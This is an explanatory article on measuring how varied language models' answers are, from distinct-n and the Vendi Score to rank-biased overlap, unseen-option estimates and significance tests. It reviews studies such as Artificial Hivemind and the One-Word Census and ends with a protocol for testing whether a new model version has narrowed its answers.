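Cuisine is just one attribute of a dinner, and the same comparison works for price, cooking time or anything else. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, give the general form. They define *generative monoculture* as a fall in the dispersion of some attribute from human-written source texts to a model's outputs:

$$\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}\big) < \text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}}\big)$$

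The function $h$ extracts the attribute from a text $x$. $P_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of source texts for the task, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of generated texts. Dispersion can be measured by entropy for categories, standard deviation for numbers, or average pairwise similarity, where higher similarity means less dispersion.

The test used reviews of 742 books, with ten human reviews per book from Goodreads and up to ten generated reviews per book for each model and setting. A classifier scored each review as positive or negative. Only 2.8% of books had human reviews with an average positivity above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were simply asked for a personalised review, every book's average was above 0.95. Asking for the review in the voice of a particular person lowered that share only slightly, to 98.9% of books for GPT-3.5 and 97.6% for GPT-4.

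Their other task was solving 100 easy programming problems. A plagiarism detector gave human solutions to the same problem a score of zero, but it scored generated solutions extremely high. The generated solutions also used a narrower range of algorithms. However, they were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and they ran faster. This narrowing in correctness and speed is desirable.

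The researchers acknowledge that their choice of attributes is subjective. They also had to guess which human texts the models had trained on, because developers rarely disclose this. And two menus with equal dispersion can still offer different options, since ten expensive dinners might vary in price as much as ten cheap ones.

### Measuring variety in free text

Dish names are easy to count. Policy ideas and gift suggestions come as sentences, which are almost never identical, so counting distinct ones is a poor measure of variety. Researchers have several other measures for answers written as sentences.

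*Distinct-n* divides the number of different runs of $n$ words by the total number of such runs. It is quick to calculate, but it can score two names for the same dish higher than two different dishes. "Spaghetti carbonara" and "pasta with bacon, egg and cheese" share no words, so they get the maximum distinct-1 score of 1. "Chicken curry" and "chicken soup" score only 0.75 because "chicken" appears twice.

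*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, which scores machine translations by how many short runs of words they share with a reference. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means repetitive wording. Like distinct-n, it measures wording rather than meaning.

*Embedding distance* tries to measure meaning. With an embedding $e_i$ for each of $n$ texts, a common version is one minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs:

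$$1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

The average dissimilarity between two random draws rises more slowly as variety grows. It is 0.5 with two equally common and wholly unrelated kinds of answer, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, fix this by turning similarities into an effective number. The evaluator builds a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are never negative and add up to one. They can therefore take the place of the shares $p_i$ in the entropy formula:

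$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Take Model A's third menu, which consists of pizza, carbonara, dal and doro wat. Suppose two dishes from the same cuisine have a similarity of 0.5 and all others 0. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two unrelated dishes each contribute an eigenvalue of 0.25, and the Italian pair contributes $(1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375$ and $(1 - 0.5)/4 = 0.125$. This gives a score of 3.75, so the menu is about as varied as 3.75 unrelated dishes. If the evaluator treated pizza and carbonara as the same dish, the score would be 2.83, which is below 3 because Italian food would then fill half the menu. Across all 20 places in Model A's menus, the score is 8.1, a little below the effective number of 9.1, which ignores the similarity between dishes. Model B scores 4 whether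 or not similarity is counted.

The score depends entirely on the similarities that go into it. In the dinner example, there is little reason to choose a similarity of 0.5 over 0.3, and similarities computed from embeddings depend on another model in ways that are hard to inspect. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an order $q$ like that of the Hill numbers. The score is more sensitive to rare items at low orders, so the paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for finding duplicates.

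### When new words carry the same content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested how well such measures work. They distinguish diversity of form (how something is said) from diversity of content (what is said). Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. The rephrased set varied in wording but kept the same meaning, so a useful measure should score the first set higher.

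For each measure, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Sets classified correctly | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding similarity | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n did best in a different test, which was to detect the temperature at which a model had written the responses. It tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of responses, at least for models of that time, such as GPT-2. So a study that raises the temperature and reports more distinct word sequences may have found only new phrasing.

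Their benchmark is also flawed because workers tended to pick dramatic endings to rephrase, which left unusually surprising text in the low-diversity sets. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) noticed this in *I've Seen How This Goes*, and it matters for the measure they propose, which relies on surprise. A base model reads the responses one after another, and if they are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score multiplies the remaining surprise by a term for how plausible each response is alone, because random noise would otherwise score highest. The measure classified 85% of the three-word completions correctly in an enlarged version of the benchmark, against 90% for embeddings. In an artificial test, one of the two scoring models wrongly gave scrambled text a higher score than coherent text with three distinct themes.

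*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity measures with GPT-4o's ratings. Models wrote sets of four sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers checked how often each measure matched its ratings on which of two sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU matched 48–53% of the time, which is about chance. The Vendi Score with embeddings matched 73–81% of the time.

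Much of that gap comes from bad text. The researchers included nonsense and sentences with the words in random order, and shuffling words creates new word sequences without adding any ideas. On pairs of such sets written by GPT-4-turbo, one version of Self-BLEU agreed with the rater only 28% of the time. On pairs of well-written sets, it agreed 74% of the time, close to the 80% of the embedding-based Vendi Score. On another task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, both scored 77%. Wording measures therefore work better on fluent text than the headline figures suggest, though they are still the worse choice.

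Average embedding distance was also misleading. It was considerably higher for the nonsense sets than for the sensible ones (42 against 27 on a scale up to 100), so any of these scores needs a quality check beside it. The standard of comparison is itself a language model, GPT-4o. When the researchers asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order, so they had it score each set separately. Those scores matched the choices of trained human annotators in 81% of a sample of pairs.

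For menus, the practical lesson is to reduce each entry to the option it names before measuring anything, after which ordinary counting works again.

### Where an option stands in the list

All the measures so far ignore order, but an item at the top of a long list is more prominent than one at the bottom. Anthropologists often ask people to list everything they can think of in a domain, such as fruits or illnesses, and treat items that come early and in many lists as more *salient*, or easier to bring to mind. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) explain the standard calculation of salience in *AnthroTools*. An item in position $k$ of a list of $n$ scores $(n + 1 - k)/n$, so the first item scores 1 and the last scores $1/n$. *Smith's S* is the item's average score over all lists, with zero for lists that leave it out.

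In Model A's menus, pizza comes first four times and is missing once, so its S is 0.8. Mole appears only once, in last place, so its S is 0.05. Biryani has an S of 0.25 for both models, although Model A lists it in only two of five menus, once second and once third, while Model B lists it last in all five. Because S combines how often an option appears with how high it ranks, it can't be used alone to find options that are disappearing.

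A menu can contain several items from the same category, which complicates scoring by category. Model A's third menu, for example, has Italian dishes in first and second place, and their scores add up to 1.75, more than the maximum for a single item. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software lets researchers count only the earliest mention of each category, which seems the sensible choice for menus.

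To compare two whole rankings, many researchers use *rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common. It goes down both lists together. At each depth $d$, the agreement $A_d$ is the number of items that the top $d$ places of both lists share, divided by $d$. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

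$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d \, p^d$$

The *persistence* $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. A low value makes the top places count for nearly everything.

Model A's first menu (pizza, tacos, dal, ramen) shares two dishes with its second (pizza, tacos, biryani, sushi) and two with its third (pizza, carbonara, dal, doro wat), so the Jaccard index is 0.33 for both pairs. Agreement over the top one, two, three and four dishes is 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for the first pair, and 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2 for the second. With $p = 0.5$, and assuming agreement stays at 1/2 beyond the fourth dish, RBO is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.77 for the second. The first pair scores higher because its shared dishes are ranked first and second in both menus.

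The persistence, $p$, has to suit the length of the menu. At the common setting of $p = 0.9$, the first four depths carry only 34% of the weight, so more than half of each score in this example would come from the assumption about ranks beyond the end of the menu. With lists of 25 items, the observed depths carry 93% of the weight.

Unranked menus are also a problem for rank-biased overlap. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that putting tied items in an arbitrary but consistent order, such as by document number, inflates the similarity between two lists because the tied items then line up in both. Listing tied dinners alphabetically would have the same effect. One of the paper's remedies is to average the agreement over all possible orders of the tied items. If a menu has no meaningful order at all, the Jaccard index is simpler.

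### Ranked lists from nine models

*Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, September 2026) presents CHOIR, a method that applies these tools to language models, treating each model as an anthropologist would treat an informant. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, received 100 open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues had selected for *Artificial Hivemind*. Each prompt asked for the model's top 25 responses, ranked by confidence. The researchers ran each prompt in two wordings and at up to three temperatures, five times each.

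A language model split every list into its numbered entries. An embedding model and a clustering program then grouped entries with similar meanings into concepts. Each prompt had its own *codebook* of concepts, shared by all nine models. Smith's S ranked the concepts for each model, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) with $p = 0.9$ measured how closely two models' rankings agreed. A cluster needed at least five entries, so the analysis may have missed the rarest ideas.

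Models will agree on some concepts by chance, and more often when the codebook is small. To estimate how much, Wigler and Tsfasman shuffled the concepts among the models 1,000 times and recalculated the overlap. The ratio of real to shuffled overlap was above 1, meaning more agreement than chance, for 93 of the 100 prompts. About half the prompts would have a ratio above 1 if the models had nothing in common.

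The prompts differed greatly, and the researchers sorted them by a *width* score:

$$W = \ln(1 + C)\left(1 - \frac{\min(R,\, 0.35)}{0.35}\right)$$

$C$ is the number of concepts in the codebook and $R$ is the average RBO between models.

| Width of prompt | Prompts | Average RBO | Average ratio to chance | Prompts above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 13 | 0.031 | 1.09 | 9 |
| High | 28 | 0.057 | 1.32 | 26 |
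| Middle | 35 | 0.135 | 1.92 | 34 |
| Low | 24 | 0.239 | 6.52 | 24 |

The narrow prompts include requests to paraphrase a sentence or to name a particular thing, where agreement is unsurprising. The models' ranked lists barely overlapped on the broad prompts, which include the meaning of life, advice for managing a team and metaphors about time. By contrast, most of the single metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river. A model asked for a list of 25 has to go beyond its usual answer, so CHOIR measures something closer to latent diversity than to what a user normally sees.

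The table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the width score includes $R$. Agreement between the models makes a prompt count as narrower, so RBO was partly guaranteed to fall from the bottom row to the top. Wigler and Tsfasman call the score a descriptive heuristic. A width measure based only on the number of concepts, or on human answers, would better test whether agreement comes from the prompt or from the models.

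CHOIR's check for *prompt echo* is more convincing. It measures the share of concepts that are very close in meaning to a term in the prompt. Models can agree simply because they all repeat words from the request, as when every answer to "ideas for a cosy pasta night" mentions pasta, but shared wording can also hide agreement. When a question about the models' own inner processes included words such as "noticing" and "effort", 78% of the concepts echoed the prompt and agreement was only 1.10 times chance. In an open version of the question without those words, 4% echoed the prompt and agreement was 2.27 times chance. Removing cue words from six of the 100 prompts reduced echo every time, but agreement between models fell for three prompts and rose for the other three.

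Although the models agree more often than chance would predict, they aren't interchangeable. Two chatbots can share their most obvious suggestions and still differ recognisably further down the list. In a further round, each of the nine models answered in the role of five invented personalities. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had produced an answer set from the concepts in it 88% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

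## How can narrowing be told from noise or a weak test?

The comparison of Models A and B treated five menus as everything each model could offer. Five menus from a real model would be a small sample, and a dish missing from them might simply not have come up yet. If an option has probability $p$ of appearing in any one menu, it appears in none of $n$ independent menus with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound for an option that never appeared:

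$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 20.

| Menus without the option | Highest probability per menu that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the dinner menus were real data, they would therefore not prove that Model B leaves out mole, which could still be on up to 45% of its menus. The brand study asked each model for 40 lists of drills, so any single model could still list Craftsman 7% of the time, although the average across all six is at most about 1.2%.

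The bound holds for an option the evaluator named in advance. Someone who searches a long catalogue for missing entries will also find some that are missing by chance. If 100 options each had a 1% chance of appearing in each menu, about five of them would be absent from 300 menus. A second batch of 300 menus would probably contain most of those five.

The earlier version's menus are also only a sample. Suppose an evaluator collects 300 menus from each version, and both versions are equally likely to list some rare dish. If the dish appears once in the 600 menus, there is a 50% chance that it was in the earlier batch. If it appears five times, the chance that all five were in the earlier batch is only about 3%. A dish that appeared once before training and never afterwards is therefore little evidence of narrowing.

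### Samples of unequal size

The number of distinct options grows with the number of menus, so two versions need equal samples. *Rarefaction* makes samples equal by calculating how many distinct options a smaller random sample would contain on average. If $m_i$ of the $n$ menus include option $i$, a random sample of $k$ menus contains on average

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

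distinct options. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses option $i$. For Model A, the result is 4 dishes from one menu, 6.6 from two, 8.3 from three, 9.4 from four and 10 from all five. Anyone who compared its five menus with just two from a later version would expect to see more than three dishes disappear even if nothing had changed.

Comparing samples of different sizes can reverse a conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues used a clustering program to count groups of similar metaphors about time. They got 42 groups from 2,150 answers by 43 older models and 31 groups from 750 answers by 15 mostly newer ones, which makes the older models look more varied. When they drew 750 answers from 15 of the older models, they got only 16 to 18 groups.

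### Estimating the options that have not appeared

Rarefaction discards data to make a fair comparison, but it doesn't estimate how much either sample missed. Biologists face the same problem when they want to know how many species an expedition missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the number of rarely seen species as a clue to the number of unseen ones, and how Efron and Thisted applied the idea to words Shakespeare never used in his known works.

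Let $f_1$ be the number of options that appeared exactly once in $n$ draws, $f_2$ the number that appeared exactly twice, and $S$ the number of distinct options so far. The *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next draw is something new, and the *Chao1* estimate of the total number of options, are

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad S_{\text{total}} \approx S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

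In the 20 places on Model A's menus, three dishes appear once and five appear twice. The chance that the next place holds a new dish is about 3/20, or 15%. Chao1 estimates a total of 10 + 9/10 = 10.9 dishes, slightly more than the ten in the example. In large samples, Chao1 tends to estimate too low, because the sample contains little evidence of very rare options. The calculation also treats the places as independent draws, which is only roughly true because a menu doesn't repeat a dish.

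These estimates can't replace the bound, as Model B shows. Each of its dishes appears five times, so $f_1 = 0$ and the Good-Turing estimate, which is a best guess, puts the chance of a new dish at zero. But in the worst case, which the bound describes, any of the missing dishes could still be on 45% of its menus. The estimate is especially unreliable for small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calculates that if some kinds of answer are much more common than others in a typical way, a sample of ten answers should miss at least one kind whenever there are more than four kinds.

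Duplicates inflate the estimates because each variant wording counts as a rare option. If Model A had once written "margherita" instead of "pizza", the estimated total would rise from 10.9 to 12.6. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in text items that models generated for several benchmark tasks. When the researchers merged only items that shared most of their words, nearly every item counted as unique, and the supply of items appeared unlimited. With a looser rule for merging the same data, Chao1 gave totals of about 191 for one task and 550 for another.

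*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed Good-Turing estimator to estimate how many more items, such as theorems, a model would name if researchers kept asking. The estimated total depends on how many further requests they assume, so that number needs to be reported with it.

### What to hold fixed

Even a large, real difference between two batches of menus may come from something other than training. The wording of the request alone can cause one. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when a smaller group of the models had to name "a precious stone". List length also matters, as it did for the metaphors about time.

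A model may not run at the temperature an evaluator requests. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 models out of 205 that offer no temperature control. The 27 OpenAI models among them reject the setting, but a few Anthropic and Google models accept it and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returns no error for a temperature setting that OpenAI itself would refuse, and the model uses its own default. An evaluator can check whether the setting works by sending the same requests at temperature 0 and seeing whether the answers become more repetitive. Parikh tested 105 models and found that the answers from 47 of them did not become more repetitive.

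Many models can also reason through a problem before answering, which often narrows their answers. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. A new version that reasons by default may therefore look narrower than an old one that didn't, even if users could undo the change by turning reasoning off.

Providers control other settings that users don't see. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default *system prompt* (instructions that the model reads before the user's request). Providers may also change which model a name refers to. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reassigned existing model names to its V4-Flash model on April 24, 2026. Anyone who used one of those names before and after that date would have compared two different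 models without knowing it.

Base models are the hardest to compare fairly because they continue text instead of answering requests. To get a menu from one, an evaluator has to write something like "Ten ideas for dinner: 1." and let the model continue. The result may be a list of dinners, a recipe or an advertisement. Some of the variety therefore disappears after supervised fine-tuning because the model has learned to answer the question. Evaluators can remove part of this effect by giving both models the same unfinished text and counting only valid dinners. They should also test the tuned model in its usual chat format, since that is how people use it.

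### How much does one model differ from itself?

Sampling alone can look like preference removal. Model A's first two menus include tacos, biryani and sushi, and its next two include none of them. If an evaluator mistook the two pairs for menus from before and after training, the removal formula would give 35%, although the model never changed. This measure counts only losses, so chance biases it upward.

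A *split-half noise floor* gives a baseline for judging how large the effect is. The evaluator randomly divides one version's menus into two halves, calculates the difference between them, and repeats this many times. A difference between versions matters only to the extent that it exceeds the average difference between halves. Each half needs to be as large as the batches in the real comparison, because smaller batches differ more by chance.

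Parikh used this method to check whether models' answers had drifted over about three months. Answers from July differed from those from September and October by 0.031 bits per category, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no answers in common. Random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028 bits, so hardly any of the apparent drift was real.

A *permutation test* turns the same idea into a probability. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure for language models. The evaluator pools the outputs from both sources, shuffles their source labels, and recalculates the difference. After many shuffles, the *p-value* is the share of shuffles in which the difference was at least as large as the original difference.

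There are only 252 ways to divide ten dinner menus into two batches of five, so we can check them all instead of shuffling at random. Model A's batch has ten distinct dishes and Model B's has four, a difference of six. The only other division with a difference that large is the same one with the labels swapped, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. Five menus from each model would be enough to show that the models differ on this request, though far too few to show that any particular dish has disappeared.

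Running many tests produces false alarms. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) made 320 comparisons of answers to altered puzzles. If none of the alterations had mattered, a 5% threshold would have flagged about 16 of them by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

A difference can also be statistically real but unimportant. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured how edits to medical case descriptions changed two models' answers. Some edits changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but no more than paraphrasing the description did. If a new model version changes the menus less than swapping "ideas" for "suggestions" in the request does, users have little reason to care.

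### Why prompts matter more than repeats

All the menus generated for one prompt, such as "cosy pasta night", share whatever is peculiar to that request. A sample of 100 menus for each of three prompts is therefore closer to three independent observations than to 300. Treating every menu as independent makes chance differences between prompts look like differences between models.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that standard statistical tests can mistake noise from prompt wording for a real difference. They had language models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes and say whether they would buy a product. They wrote 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers, split them into two groups, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups paraphrased the same message, so a test with a 5% threshold should have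 found a preference about 5% of the time. The sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test found one more than 80% of the time in some settings. The tests treated each shopper as independent evidence, but a paraphrase that made one simulated shopper more willing to buy tended to have the same effect on the others.

Their solution is to average over the shoppers for each paraphrase and then shuffle whole paraphrases. For menus, the evaluator calculates each prompt's change in variety, then randomly keeps or reverses its sign. The p-value is the share of sign combinations that give an average change at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With five prompts there are only 32 combinations, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 6%, no matter how many menus each prompt has.

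Helm and Priebe also tested how to divide a fixed number of requests between paraphrases and repeats. For nearly every model, 20 paraphrases with five repeats each detected a real difference (sneakers against boots) more often than five paraphrases with 20 repeats each. Missing options call for more repeats rather than more paraphrases, because showing that mole has disappeared from the answers to one request takes hundreds of repeats of that request.

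The same rule applies to confidence intervals. A *bootstrap* draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the average change, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Similar prompts should be drawn together as a group. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how models learn during training, first draws whole sentence templates, then items within them. Some of its experiments have only three templates, and it warns that their intervals are based on very few groups.

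### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The argument over *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., October 2025) is mostly about what a similarity score should be compared with. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended queries, sampled 50 answers per query from each model at temperature 1.0, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They embedded every answer and measured the cosine similarity between pairs.

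When one model answered the same query repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same query averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page word for word, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer. Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. A sampling method meant to increase variety left most pairs similar, so they concluded that the remedy has to come from training.

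Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis in September 2026, using answers from 43 models that the original team had shared with them. They first checked the two clusters, which the original team had shown in a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings. Two dimensions kept only 18% of the variation in the shared data. Three clustering methods applied to many more dimensions found 4, 5 and 42 clusters at their main settings. Labelling each answer by what it compared time to gave a clearer result, with rivers in 90.2% of answers, thieves in 4.5%, weaving in 3.3%, and many rarer comparisons. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because it had the least variety within models of the 12 topics in a new set of answers.

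This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Answers are less varied when 90% of them share one idea than when they split into two clusters of similar size. The rare comparisons matter for the remedy because they show that the models can produce other metaphors without retraining.

The more damaging criticism is that the baseline uses pairs of answers to different queries. Those answers have different subjects, so nearly any two answers to the same query will be more similar to each other. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same query with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs by having a language model label each answer's main idea and, separately, by clustering the answers' embeddings.

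| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labelled) | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clustered) | 32% |
| Same query, all pairs | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea. But pairs in the original data pass this threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do, which is good evidence that models repeat ideas. It doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people would, because people who answer the same question also repeat each other, and neither paper has human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

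Their own baseline may be too strict. It comes from language models' answers, so a style that many models share could make different ideas look more similar and hide some of the convergence. They found no sign of this effect between answers to different queries, but they couldn't rule it out for answers to the same query.

Another of the original results lacked a reference point. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight of the 25 models on average, and they took this as a sign of convergence. The number would be 1 if every model answered in its own distinct way, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is between the two, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 genuinely different writers.

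Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion about training, because the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence that other remedies, such as rewording the prompt, would fail. Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they had already acknowledged in their paper that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of variation and that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple. For now, studies that include people, such as the one on uses for a rope, are better evidence that models are narrower than humans.

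### Stories with and without a beginning

*Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project, reports that the gap in diversity between models and people can disappear. Ghods, Liu and colleagues compared stories from two Reddit forums with stories by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. On one forum, people write stories from a prompt of a few sentences, and the models received the same prompts. On the other, people post complete stories, and the models received the first half of each and wrote the rest.

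With only a short prompt, the models' stories were clearly less varied than people's. Variation in style, measured over features such as punctuation and sentence structure, was 2.11 for people and between 0.34 and 0.50 for the models, and the models' stories were closer together in embedding space. When the models had half a story to continue, their style variation was between 1.67 and 2.40, above the 1.49 for people, and the embedding similarities of human and generated texts overlapped completely. Giving the models 30% or 70% of the story instead made little difference.

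This result is weaker than the title suggests. Each of the 100 openings came from a different human story, with its own characters and setting, so a model that always continued a given opening in the same way could still produce 100 different texts. A fairer test would ask for many continuations of the same opening. The openings were also long, at 150 to 600 words (30% of a story of 500 to 2,000 words). Even with that much context, a gap in tone remained. About 30% of the human stories had a negative tone, while the models leaned towards positive ones in both settings.

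The study also included a weak test. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the stories into key points and counted clusters among them, but the number of clusters varied greatly with the clustering program's settings. Such an unstable measure could easily miss a real difference. Ghods and colleagues say in a note that their results reveal more about flaws in similarity measures than about homogenisation.

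Most requests for menus resemble the short prompts. "Give me some dinner ideas" supplies almost no context, so nothing in this study suggests that the menu will be as varied as people's suggestions. Someone who mentions half a cabbage, a toddler and 20 minutes may get a less typical list. Different users would then see different menus because their circumstances differ, but each of them could still get the same menu every time. Bare and detailed requests therefore need separate test results.

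### Testing a new version

The following protocol tests whether a new model version offers narrower menus than the old one. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Before collecting any menus, write down what counts as a separate option, which categories and measures to use, and how large a change would matter.
2. Choose a few dozen requests that people really make, with two or more wordings of each. Include both bare requests and requests with details about the person asking.
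3. Give both versions the same wording, list length, system prompt and reasoning setting. Check that the temperature setting works. Send the requests to both versions during the same days, in random order, and record the exact model names.
4. Collect about 20 menus per wording from each version to compare variety. To look for missing options, pick a few requests and collect at least 300 menus for each from both versions.
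5. Pool the menus and hide which version wrote them. Then merge different names for the same option and discard invalid ones.
6. Reduce both versions to the same number of menus. For each request, calculate the number of distinct options and the effective number, both within menus and overall.
7. Split the old version's menus into random halves to find the noise floor. Test the average change by reversing the signs of whole requests, and calculate its confidence interval by resampling whole requests. Keep all wordings of a request together.
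8. Check that the analysis can detect narrowing at all. In a copy of the old menus, replace every appearance of the rarest tenth of options with more common ones, and run the same analysis on it. If the analysis misses this change, a finding of "no narrowing" between the real versions means little.
9. List the options that appeared in at least five of the old version's 300 menus and in none of the new version's. Collect another 300 menus from the new version, and report only the options that are still missing, along with the share of people who want each one.

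## How narrow are current models' answers?

Most current models give the same one or two answers when repeatedly asked to name a tree or a fruit, and other models usually give those answers too. The broadest evidence is Parikh's *One-Word Census* (latest version October 2026), which avoids the dispute over similarity scores by checking only whether two words match. It is much less clear whether newer models are narrower than older ones, and studies of this have conflicting results.

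Parikh's 96 requests include "Name a tree", "Name a virtue" and "Pick a word", each followed by an instruction to reply with one word only. Each of the 105 models received each request eight times, each time in a fresh chat with no system prompt and at a requested temperature of 1. A program reduced every reply to a single lower-case word and merged plurals and spelling variants. This left 78,348 valid answers, from models as old as GPT-3.5 and as new as GPT-6.1.

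In the median category, the most common answer makes up 58% of models' answers, and in 28 of the 96 categories it makes up at least 80%. Oak accounts for 95% of the trees named, hammer for 95% of the tools, rose for 92% of the flowers and carrot for 92% of the vegetables. Answers are most evenly spread for virtues, where honesty accounts for 23%. "Pick a word" allows any word, yet 372 of 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common, "apple", came up 44 times.

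Parikh tested several simple explanations for this, but none accounts for it. Small or obscure models aren't responsible, because "serendipity" has an even higher share (49%) among the 87 models from the larger labs. Models also don't just repeat the most common words. Potato is a more common word than carrot, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. If models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the most common answer would have averaged 12% of the total instead of 63%. The one-word instruction matters little for most categories. Without it, oak still came first in 95% of replies about trees. Names of people are an exception. The usual painter was Picasso when the answer had to be one word and Vincent van Gogh when it didn't.

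A one-word answer is closer to the first item on a menu than to the whole menu. A model that always answers "oak" when asked for one tree might still list nine others when asked for ten. The Census therefore shows how strongly models agree on a first choice and how often they repeat it, but gives little evidence about variety within a list.

### How unusual is each model?

To compare models, Parikh calculates the *answer-choice surprisal* of every answer $a$:

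$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $\text{count}(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and $V$ is the number of different answers that they and the model gave between them. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, in bits. Each extra bit means its answers are half as likely to come from the other models.

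Suppose the other models named 100 trees: 90 oaks, 9 maples and 1 pine. A model answers "oak" seven times and "baobab" once, so $V$ is 4. Each oak scores $-\log_2(91/104)$, or 0.19 bits, and the baobab scores $-\log_2(1/104)$, or 6.70 bits. The average is 1.0 bits, most of it from the baobab. Another model that answers "maple" all eight times scores 3.4 bits, although it never varies. Surprisal measures how far a model departs from the others, so we also need the number of different answers it gives in eight tries to measure how much its own answers vary.

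| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Answers other than the modal one | Different answers in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.51 | 56% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
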